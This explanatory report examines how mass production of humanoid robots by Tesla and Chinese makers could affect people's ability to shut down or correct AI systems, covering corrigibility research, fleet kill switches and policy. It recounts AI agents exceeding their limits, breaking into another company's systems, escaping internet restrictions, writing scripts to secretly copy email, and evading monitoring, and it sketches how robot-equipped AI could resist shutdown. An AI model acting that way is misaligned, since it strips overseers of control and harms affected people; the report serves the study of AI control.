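# How large-scale robot production affects the controllability of AI systems

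## What controlling an AI system means and how robots could change it

Companies and governments plan to build millions of humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in the same places and use the same tools. Many of these companies and governments also want AI to run more factories, transport and services. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are software in data centres, and they depend on people for electricity, repairs, new chips and almost every other physical task. Large numbers of capable robots would reduce that dependence. People disagree about whether this would also make advanced AI harder to switch off or correct. The disagreement is partly about engineering (how fast factories can build robots, and what happens when someone presses stop) and partly about economics and politics.

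In this report, controllability means that the people responsible for an AI system can shut it down or correct it when they decide to. Shutting it down means stopping it from running, and correcting it means changing its goals, behaviour or software while it stays in use. A hospital whose delivery robots pass too close to patients would want to correct them with an overnight update and have them back at work in the morning. It would want to shut them down if they began to ignore the staff.

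*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the same distinction, between turning a system off and altering its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. According to the paper, a system can be expected to resist both because either intervention will usually rank poorly under the reward function it already has. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the standard term for a system that does not resist, "corrigible". In their definition, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), such a system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

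Later work has made the demand more exact. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances and do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances. The circumstances matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because cutting off a chatbot mid-sentence rarely hurts anyone, but a humanoid that loses power while carrying a wardrobe on a staircase will fall. Carey (2023), in *Human Control*, examines how a system might avoid shutdown without tampering with its off switch. A chatbot could steer the conversation so that its user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked. Carey's formal condition, shutdown instructability, requires the agent to follow the shutdown instruction without improperly influencing the person who gives it, and he proves that meeting this condition preserves human control.

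These are conditions on how the AI behaves. Controllability also depends on wiring, ownership, law and whether the person who can shut the system down is willing to do it. Robots could change all of those without any change to the model. Monitoring a system is also different from being able to stop it, and the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as two separate principles for AI agents.

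A shutdown may stop one machine, a fleet (many robots or vehicles that share software and a remote operator), or every copy of a model. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy, and stopping one copy does not stop the others.

### Control of software in late 2026

Events in 2026 tested how well a developer can stop AI that has no body. In July, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) went far outside their limits during an evaluation at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

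OpenAI could still stop them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, that staff began halting the evaluation runs the same day, and that the company later quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had kept that model for internal use, so it could quarantine every known copy on its own.

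The halt came too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face, which had begun on 11 July. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why they ended. The halt a week later did cut short what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own network.

How serious this was depends on which part of control is meant. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For some days OpenAI neither directed nor constrained its agents, and then it stopped them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, emphasizes the failure to direct and constrain them. He told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure, according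 to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that halting this incident gives no assurance about agents that are more capable, harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do, but the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

OpenAI stopped much more than the offending runs. Immediately after the incident, it suspended research use of its frontier models wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the latest models it meant to release, and a hold on its largest planned run. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI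 in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic also paused some training after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got round its internet restrictions, and the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the missing automatic stop left people confused about whether the run should have stopped at all.

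OpenAI paused again, this time halting training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" in future as well. Training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI planned a new training run with more alignment work instead of bringing back the model that had evaded its restrictions. This suggests that it trusted its ability to stop that model more than its ability to correct it.

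A disclosure on 18 November supports the same conclusion. An OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads). If so, training meant to correct one fault caused another.

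The company responded to the September failure with a central stop system, which it announced on 9 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job receives an identity number. To get output from a model, the job passes that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with a central service that the job still has permission. Once someone revokes the permission, the engine refuses the job's requests. The 35 seconds arise because engines briefly store the results of recent permission checks to cope with the volume of requests. If the central service goes down, engines refuse all requests, a rule that engineers call failing closed.

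None of this depends on the job's own code obeying a stop order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argued for something similar, a shutdown module that was simple and small enough for engineers to verify and that would work even if the programmers had made large errors elsewhere in the system. Control Room is much larger than that, and outsiders have little evidence of how well it performs. OpenAI has released no independent test results, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. The 35 seconds also start only when a stop order arrives, so a person or a system must notice the problem first. In October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities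 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A leading developer in late 2026 can stop AI that runs on its own computers, though late and at some expense. It cannot revoke permission on a machine that belongs to someone else, and OpenAI expects outside models, including open-source ones, to match its July agents soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. This is a forecast, and Amodei is arguing for slower development, but it describes the case in which stopping one system differs most from stopping every copy.

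### Where a robot's AI runs

Robots complicate control because their AI may run in two places. To stay upright, a humanoid must send its motors new commands many times a second. A wireless link is too slow and unreliable for that, so balance and reflexes run on a computer inside the robot. Understanding a spoken request or working out how to clear a table usually takes a larger model, but can tolerate a short delay. The maker can run this model on board, which requires more hardware, produces more heat and drains the battery faster. It can also run the model in a data centre that the robot reaches over the network, or combine the two approaches.

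Where the planning model runs determines what an off switch turns off. If the model is in a data centre, the operator can withdraw it from the whole fleet at once, much as Control Room cuts off a research job. Each robot then still has its reflexes but no plan. Whether it stands still, sits down or finishes carrying a tray depends on what the maker programmed for a lost connection, and a careless choice there can hurt someone.

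If the AI runs entirely on board, the robot keeps working after the data centre is closed. A button on its back stops only that robot. Stopping the whole fleet requires a signal that reaches every robot and that every robot's software obeys, so a robot in a cellar without reception would carry on. The maker could narrow this gap by having each robot request renewed permission every few minutes and halt if no answer comes. This design fails closed, so an outage at the permission service would also stop every robot that is working properly.

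How an operator corrects a robot's behaviour also depends on where its model runs. Replacing a model in a data centre changes the behaviour of every robot that uses it. On-board software has to be updated on each machine, and owners may delay or refuse the update. Removing a model also leaves the robot's body intact, and another model could control it.

### Four routes to weaker control, and what stands in the way

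AI systems currently depend on human labour, which gives people a form of control over them that nobody designed. Every system relies on an AI production stack, which consists of the mines, chip factories, power plants and data centres that make and run it, and the labour that maintains them. If the workers left, the AI would fail as parts wore out, even if it resisted shutdown. Robots able to do all of that work would end this dependence, and an AI with such robots would be what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls self-sufficient. Robots that did only nine-tenths of the jobs in a chip factory would leave the AI reliant on people for the rest, and the robots themselves would need parts and repair. Building enough of them would take years of visible construction, giving governments time to change their minds. Withdrawing labour might take months to disable an AI, while a power switch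 acts in seconds, so losing this form of control would matter most if quicker methods had already failed.

Robots could also give an AI physical means to resist. The agents of July could act only on things connected to a network, so they could not physically stop a technician from unplugging a power cable. An AI that controlled robots could bar a door or keep repairing whatever people disconnected. It would not need to own the robots if it could hijack a fleet through its update channel. Robots are easier to contain than software, however. A robot cannot copy itself across a network in minutes, people can see it and fence it in, and its battery runs down without a charger. Machine-safety law adds controls such as the emergency stop, which brings a machine to a safe halt and overrides its other commands. These limits matter less if robots come to charge, repair and guard one another, so the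 danger grows with the number of robots and the range of work they can do.

Operators may not use a shutdown switch even if it works perfectly. The pauses of 2026 mainly affected research, yet OpenAI still remarked on how expensive they were. September's two and a half hours of confusion involved a single research run. If robots ran hospital supplies, ports and food warehouses, stopping them would affect people who had no part in the decision, and an official with doubtful evidence might well wait for better evidence. Operators can limit this dependence. They can often stop robots one ward or one warehouse at a time, which is harder with a central model that serves everyone. They can also keep staff who still know the work, or return the robots to last month's software instead of shutting them down. Maintaining these options costs money every year and earns it back only in an emergency, so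 competition would push firms to do without them.

The last worry is the number of robots and who owns them. Control Room works because one company runs all the infrastructure it governs. Robots would be spread across homes, farms and barracks in many countries and would come from rival makers. Some would be offline or running open models that their owners had installed. No single command would reach them all, and nobody would have the authority to give it. Numbers alone are less of a problem, because an operator can stop a million robots that depend on one service almost as easily as a thousand. Scattered ownership also offers some protection, because a fault or a takeover in one maker's fleet leaves the others untouched, and each owner has a stop button within reach. If a single maker had a million connected robots, it could halt them all quickly, but anyone who captured its command channel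 could also halt them or make them do something else.

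## Tesla's plan to build Optimus robots by the million

Tesla, the American electric-car company that Elon Musk runs, wants to build a million connected robots a year, and later ten million. Its humanoid, Optimus, went into production in Fremont, California, in the autumn of 2026. Tesla has not disclosed how many it has made, and no outside customer has one yet. Tesla intends to supply nearly everything itself, including the robots, most of the machines that make them, the AI that runs them and eventually the chips. This matters for controllability because it would put a handful of people in charge of a very large number of robots.

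### What exists so far

Tesla told shareholders on 21 October 2026 that it had started making Optimus on its high-volume lines at Fremont. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), the company called these "the first production-quality bots we've built" and claimed they prove the manufacturing process is fit for a commercial product. The lines occupy the space where Tesla used to assemble its Model S and Model X cars.

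At this stage, "production" could mean many robots or very few. Tesla's own table of factory capacity listed Fremont as in "initial ramp" and a second Optimus plant, in Texas, as under "construction", according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The company gave no unit count or price. By 3 December, the day of its annual shareholder meeting, it had still published no figure for robots built or delivered, according to the German investors' article *Tesla Aktie*.

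In a July 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, Tesla described Fremont as a construction site and expected production "later this year". Some coverage overstates the programme's progress. Teslarati's *New drone video shows Tesla's Optimus Factory reaching a turning point* (2026) says that Fremont has been mass-producing robots since January and is on course to make tens of thousands this year. The filing is better evidence, and it makes tens of thousands of robots in 2026 unlikely.

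The first robots generate training data in an internal programme called Optimus Academy rather than doing useful work. Tesla plans to use them in its own factories afterwards. At the end of 2026, Tesla's production line is running slowly, and the number of robots in training is unknown.

### What Tesla has promised

Tesla designed the Fremont line for a million robots a year. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Musk said in October that most of the equipment for that capacity was already in the building and that output should climb to about 20,000 robots a week. Several headlines dated this to the end of 2027, but on the call Musk said he expected it to take at least a year and perhaps a little longer, according to dpa-AFX's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026).

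At 20,000 a week, Tesla would make 1.04 million robots a year, about 65 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that the research group Epoch AI estimates the whole world made in 2025. Even if Tesla reaches that weekly rate in December 2027, it will not have built a million robots that year, because Musk expects production to rise slowly at first.

The Texas factory is supposed to be ten times larger. Its steel frame was nearly complete in September, and Tesla aims to start high-volume production there in summer 2027. Tesla has set no date for its long-term target of ten million robots a year. It has only just begun making the third version of Optimus. In October 2025, Musk linked the ten million figure to the fourth version and suggested 50 to 100 million for the fifth.

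Tesla plans to deliver the first robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, and to supply homes later. Musk kept to this timetable at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, when he predicted that a useful robot would be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) cautions that nearly everything he announced there was a target rather than something Tesla had already delivered. He has talked of a price between $20,000 and $30,000, but Tesla has not confirmed one.

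### Missed dates and unsolved parts

Musk's earlier forecasts for Optimus were too optimistic. He predicted 5,000 robots in 2025 and probably missed that number, according to The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*. In October 2025, Longport reported that Tesla had moved the start of its production line back to late 2026, and Musk said he would probably unveil the third version early in 2026. By April 2026 he had postponed the unveiling again and was promising production in late July or August, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). The announcement that production had begun came in October, when the public had still not seen the new robot.

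Tesla did meet the revised target of starting before the end of 2026. Its start dates have slipped by months or a year, and its volume forecasts have been much less reliable. It would be unwise to plan on a million Optimus robots a year by early 2028, but the line could still reach that rate later, because Tesla has already paid for most of it.

The hands are the hardest part of Optimus to engineer. Human fingers get much of their strength from muscles in the forearm, and Optimus copies this by putting most of its hand motors there. Musk told analysts in October 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). They were still the hardest part a year later. Musk also keeps returning to the problem of reliability, since a robot that needs frequent repair saves its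 owner very little labour. He hopes to finish the work on reliability and service life by the end of 2027.

Tesla also has to find or make about 10,000 unique parts for Optimus, and Musk expects output to rise only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest, least lucky" of them. Car makers can buy from an established supply chain, but humanoid makers have none, so Tesla produces many of the components itself. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*, writes that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers (the compact gears in their joints), about six times current world production.

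Tesla depends on China for some of the parts it cannot make itself. The Russian news report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists China's export limits on rare-earth magnets, which are used in compact electric motors, among the project's unsolved problems. In September Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as mass-production partners for Optimus components. This dependence gives the Chinese government some power over how fast the fleet grows, but no way to stop robots that are already working.

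The obstacle that matters most for controllability is the robots' AI. Musk said in July 2026 that no humanoid robot could yet do generalized tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, according to a transcript from AllMind. He was promoting Optimus as the first that would do such tasks. If he is right about today's robots, a million of them could not keep a power station or a chip factory running, and AI systems would depend on human labour almost as much as before.

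### How Tesla would run the robots

Tesla is designing its own chip, AI5, for its cars and Optimus. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), volume production is due in the second quarter of 2027, and the chip has roughly ten times the computing power of its predecessor, AI4. The robots now leaving Fremont therefore lack the chip, which Tesla plans to fit during 2027.

A more powerful chip lets more of the AI run inside the machine. On the October 2025 call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that running a reasoning model on a server would be easier, but a car has to make decisions in real time, so the model has to fit into the car's computer. Musk said on the same call that most of the intelligence Tesla developed for its cars transfers to Optimus. If Tesla uses the same design for Optimus, each robot will carry its planning model on board, so shutting down a data centre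 would not stop it.

Optimus's speech, by contrast, probably depends on a network connection. Musk said in 2025 that the robot uses Grok, the large model from his company xAI, to recognise and produce speech, and that Grok was far too big to run in a car. An Optimus that lost its connection could therefore keep stacking boxes but fail to recognise a shouted order to stop, unless Tesla also gives it a small on-board program that recognises a few emergency words.

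All the robots would run versions of one model. Tesla has millions of cars sending back driving data but no comparable fleet of robots, so it wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in the Academy. The robots start from recordings of people, then practise in simulation and in the real world, and what they learn goes into the next version of the model. Tesla expects to have 400 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2026 for training both its cars and its robots.

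Shared training makes Optimus robots easier to correct. If they gripped people's arms too tightly, Tesla could retrain the model once and send the result to all of them. But a flaw that Tesla missed in testing would also reach all of them, and in a factory staffed entirely by Optimus, every robot could fail in the same way at around the same time.

Tesla's practice with its cars is the best guide to how it would deliver such updates. It sends the cars new driving software over the network, and in 2025 owners in the United States could get a major new version early by choosing "advanced software" in the settings. A company that bought 500 Optimus robots would want to know whether it could refuse an update, and whether Tesla could switch off robots it had already sold. Being able to refuse updates would protect the buyer against a bad or hijacked update, but it would also slow down an urgent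 correction.

For the Cybercab, its two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, Tesla built remote controls for its own staff before building them for owners. Tesla staff move a Cybercab remotely when it gets stuck. The software that would let a private owner do the same is unfinished, which is one reason Tesla has held back sales. This order makes sense for a fleet that Tesla mostly operates itself. If Tesla develops Optimus's controls in the same order, early buyers will depend on the company for anything more complicated than stopping the robot with a button.

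Terafab, a chip factory planned jointly by Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, would bring chip production under Musk's companies too. Tesla has said that two outside manufacturers, TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, will make its AI5 chip, and either could in principle refuse to supply it. Musk says Terafab is needed because existing suppliers will not expand production as fast as he wants. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips", he said in March, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's TERAFAB project*. Early construction has begun in Texas. Accounts of the December meeting disagree about when the factory will open. 凤凰网科技 gives a target of late 2028 for volume production, while Webtekno's *Tesla, Optimus Robotunun Seri Üretim Tarihi Belli Oldu* (2026) reports no firm date. A working Terafab would remove the check that outside chip makers now provide, although it would still need other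 companies' machines and materials, and many human workers.

### Who could stop the fleet

Tesla can currently stop every production Optimus without much trouble, because it makes the robots, keeps them for its own use and employs the people who work beside them. Musk has also said that an Optimus could work plugged in all day instead of stopping to charge. Cutting the building's power would stop such a robot immediately if it had no battery, and within hours if it did.

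Stopping the robots becomes more complicated once customers own them. A worker could still halt the nearest robot with an emergency stop, and a warehouse manager could shut down the robots on one site, but only Tesla could send a command to all of them. A government that wanted to stop the whole fleet would have to order Tesla to do it, and Tesla might not comply promptly. Its handling of the Cybercab, which has no brake pedal, gives some reason to doubt that it would. US rules generally require a brake pedal, and a manufacturer can get an exemption for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla did not apply for one and has been increasing production anyway, which has led to a dispute with the road-safety regulator.

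Musk raised the question of who within Tesla would control its robots on 22 October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on his pay package, worth up to $1 trillion. He told analysts his main worry was that he might build "this enormous robot army" and then be ousted. (AlphaStreet's transcript has "outset", evidently a mishearing.) He wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over the robots and said he would not feel comfortable building them without it. He was asking for votes at the time, which gave him a reason to make the stakes sound high, and he chose the word "army" for machines that Tesla intends to sell to factories.

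Shareholders approved the package by a wide margin. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that Musk now owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and has voting control of SpaceX, and that the two companies are discussing a merger but have not agreed terms. It is therefore not yet known how much power he would have over the combined company. For now Tesla's board can dismiss him, but some investors doubt that it would. 世界新聞網's *馬斯克股東會暢談AI願景逾一小時 特斯拉、SpaceX世紀合併案不揭底牌* reports that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, voted in December against re-electing the chair, Robyn Denholm, and another director, JB Straubel, because it considered them not independent enough of Musk. Both directors kept their seats.

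Musk having strong influence over the robots is a different problem from an AI that nobody can stop. If a million robots halt whenever he tells them to, they are controllable, but the risk is that they would also follow his other orders, and later his successor's. If Tesla lost control to an AI, the robots would do something no one at the company had ordered and continue after Tesla told them to stop.

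The remedies for these two problems partly conflict. A command that one person can give and nobody can block is good protection against a misbehaving AI, because it is quick and leaves no doubt about who decides, but a would-be autocrat would want the same power. Tesla could require two or three people, including someone from outside the company, to approve any order to the whole fleet, but they might take too long to agree in an emergency. One compromise is to let any of several people halt the fleet but require all of them to approve restarting it or giving it new instructions. Someone could still abuse the power to halt the fleet, which would harm everyone who relied on the robots.

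An AI or a criminal that took control of Tesla's update channel would gain Musk's influence over the robots without needing shareholders' approval. The safest arrangement would therefore keep the stop command on a separate system that the intruder could not disable through the update channel.

Even with such a system in place, Tesla would have strong reasons not to use it. Musk estimated at the December meeting that Optimus could eventually account for about 80% of the company's revenue, though MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that he called this a rough guess. If the share were even half that, stopping the fleet would cut off a large part of Tesla's income.

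## China's humanoid robot makers and its programme to put AI into industry

Chinese companies already make humanoids by the tens of thousands, while Tesla has yet to deliver an Optimus to a customer. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. About 150 Chinese firms make humanoids, so no single company could halt all the robots. The Chinese government might be able to, but it is also the main promoter of AI in Chinese industry, and its rivalry with the United States gives it a reason to keep them running.

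### Who makes the robots and who buys them

AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026. This was 43.1% of the world total, according to Counterpoint Research figures that the company cites in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. Its rival Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

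UBTech focuses on industrial robots and sells far fewer. *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026) reports that UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier, and made a net loss of 339 million yuan ($50 million). 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地* (2026) reports that Unitree aims to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, and that UBTech plans to deliver at least 10,000 industrial ones over 2026 and 2027. To meet its target, UBTech would have to deliver about 500 a month from July 2026, more than three times its rate in the first half.

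Official figures are higher than market analysts' figures. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said in October that China had produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and would pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. Counterpoint's figures imply only about 22,500 shipments worldwide in the same six months. Makers may have built many robots they had not yet shipped, and the ministry may count more kinds of machine as humanoids. Even Counterpoint's figure is well above the 14,400 that Chinese makers shipped in all of 2025.

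Many buyers want to study the robots rather than put them to work. Unitree and others have sold thousands to universities and other robot makers, and factories do not yet use humanoids at scale. State bodies are also important customers. State Grid, the electricity utility, has ordered 6.8 billion yuan ($1 billion) worth of humanoid, dual-armed and other robots, according to The Business Times' *How many will survive?*, and China Post and the delivery company SF Express are introducing humanoids in their logistics centres. UBTech has a 264 million yuan contract for a project in Fangchenggang, near the Vietnamese border. Geekweek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo* lists the robots' tasks there as patrols, inspections, logistics and managing crowds at border crossings. Households may be the next buyers, as UBTech claimed 11,000 orders for a consumer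 model before delivering any, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026).

The state also buys robots to train them. At a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, instructors in virtual-reality headsets remotely control humanoids to sort crates, pack noodles and make coffee. A novice needs an average of 300 attempts to teach a robot one correct movement, and an experienced instructor needs about 50. These figures come from a Reuters investigation, summarised by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа in *Хуманоидните роботи не са достатъчно умни*. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, complained in March that much of what people see is dancing presented as work. China could now switch off nearly all its humanoids and lose very little output.

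### Warnings of a glut

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is concerned that the industry is growing too fast. On 27 November 2025 its spokesperson, Li Chao, warned that very similar products from more than 150 companies could crowd out research and development, as Zhang and Woo reported for Reuters. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called this a rare official expression of concern. Goldman Sachs had already warned that makers were expanding capacity without actual orders, according to eNCA's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk*.

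Li warned again in August 2026, this time against a "herd-like rush", according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). On 9 October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to avoid blind investment in fashionable technologies. Investors had become nervous too. Unitree's shares fell in mid-October to more than 60% below their opening price in August, then partly recovered, according to 24 часа's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%*.

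If the bubble bursts, some makers will fail, and their customers will own robots that nobody updates. The owners could still switch the robots off, but correcting a software fault would be much harder. McNamee reports in *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector* that the NDRC has promised better rules for entering and leaving the market. Those rules could require a failing company to hand its update service to someone else.

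### AI Plus and the plans that followed

The State Council (2025) set out "AI Plus", China's programme for spreading AI through the economy, in its August 2025 *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. "Industry" includes factories, farming and services, and "livelihoods" ranges from schools to elderly care. The State Council wants "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

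These targets give little information about robots. The State Council does not define penetration, and its category of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars and wearables as well as robots, so China could reach 70% with hardly any humanoids.

The State Council wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but its document does not define "controllable" either. The most specific passage on safety deals with opaque models, hallucinations (plausible but false output) and biased algorithms, and calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The document gives officials numerical targets for adoption but none for control. An emergency response could include a shutdown, but the document does not require anyone to ensure that AI systems can be stopped or to give staff the right to overrule them. Such duties may exist elsewhere in Chinese law, since documents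 like this one set a direction and leave binding rules to ministries and legislators.

AI Plus also promotes open-source AI and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. Open models let a factory inspect and adapt the software it depends on, but their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

In January 2026, MIIT and seven other agencies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 typical applications by 2027. The agencies want benchmark production lines for humanoids, and they want agents inside machine tools and industrial robots to increase the machines' "autonomous decision-making". The plan also covers steel, power equipment and the design of electronic components, all of which are part of the AI production stack. The National Development and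 Reform Commission (2025) and the National Energy Administration have a similar plan for energy.

The factory plan is more specific about control than AI Plus. The agencies propose to explore ways to register agents, verify their identity and manage what they can access. If regulators made this compulsory, they could revoke one agent's access without stopping the others, much as OpenAI's Control Room does with research jobs. The plan also encourages manufacturers to test their large models regularly and filter out malicious commands.

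Rules for humanoids are only starting to appear. China has approved its first six national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. On 2 December, MIIT proposed a mandatory ethics standard, aimed mainly at privacy and at robots that encourage emotional dependence. It would let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The most useful proposal for controllability is a unique, tamper-proof identifier for every robot, which would help a regulator trace all the machines with a dangerous fault.

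### Which decisions pass to AI in a factory

UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou, designed to make more than 10,000 humanoids a year, still relies on people for much of the work. Robots load and unload pallets, but workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid with the help of robotic arms. Engineers use a full-scale digital model of the plant to test how materials will move and adjust the process before changing the real line, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*.

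UBTech's Walker robots also carry, sort and deliver parts at the carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor. For industrial jobs, UBTech uses both remote control and AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. When the AI controls the robot, it determines how to grip a part and where to put it, while staff decide what the factory makes and how the line runs. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, so a misbehaving robot would not have to stop when its battery ran down.

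MIIT's plan would pass more important decisions to AI. The agencies want AI to schedule production, inspect quality and adjust industrial processes. They also want manufacturing systems that respond to changed orders by themselves and rearrange the production line in real time. For business decisions, they propose only "assisted" support, which leaves the choice to managers.

The AI that is most disruptive to switch off in a factory may be scheduling software rather than a humanoid. Stopping the model that schedules every job could leave the whole plant idle, while stopping a pallet robot delays a few pallets.

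### Foreign robots and remote access

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications equipment regulator, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the rule covers all foreign countries but in practice targets China, and that the Chinese government accused the United States of protectionism. New foreign models cannot get the authorisation they need. Americans can still import, sell and use models the FCC had already approved, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026).

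US officials worry about hacking, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Steptoe's *FCC adds advanced robotic devices to the Covered List*. Reports of vulnerabilities in Chinese robots have strengthened those fears, according to IANS's *Battle for robotic artificial intelligence standards triggers fresh US restrictions on China*. Even if the robots had no vulnerabilities, a foreign government could order their maker to disable an American port or warehouse through the update channel. An owner who blocked that channel would also block urgent corrections, as with Optimus.

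The FCC is allowing robots it has already authorised to receive software updates, including patches for vulnerabilities, until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Ending the updates then would close one route for an attack, but any flaws not fixed by then would remain.

China announced its own restrictions on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots, joints and software abroad. The Chinese government cites military uses such as reconnaissance, while The Straits Times describes the move as tit-for-tat. Daily Sabah's *China tightens robot export controls, Unitree shares slide* reports that the hardware limits exempt certain one- and two-legged robots, which may include some humanoids, but that the software controls apply to every type of legged robot.

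### Would either country stop first?

Rivalry could make the Chinese and American governments reluctant to use a shutdown switch. Suppose factories in both countries come to depend on robots and industrial AI, and officials find signs of a serious fault in widely used models. If only China pauses, it loses output and American firms take its customers. If the United States pauses, China can gain by carrying on. In this prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone paused.

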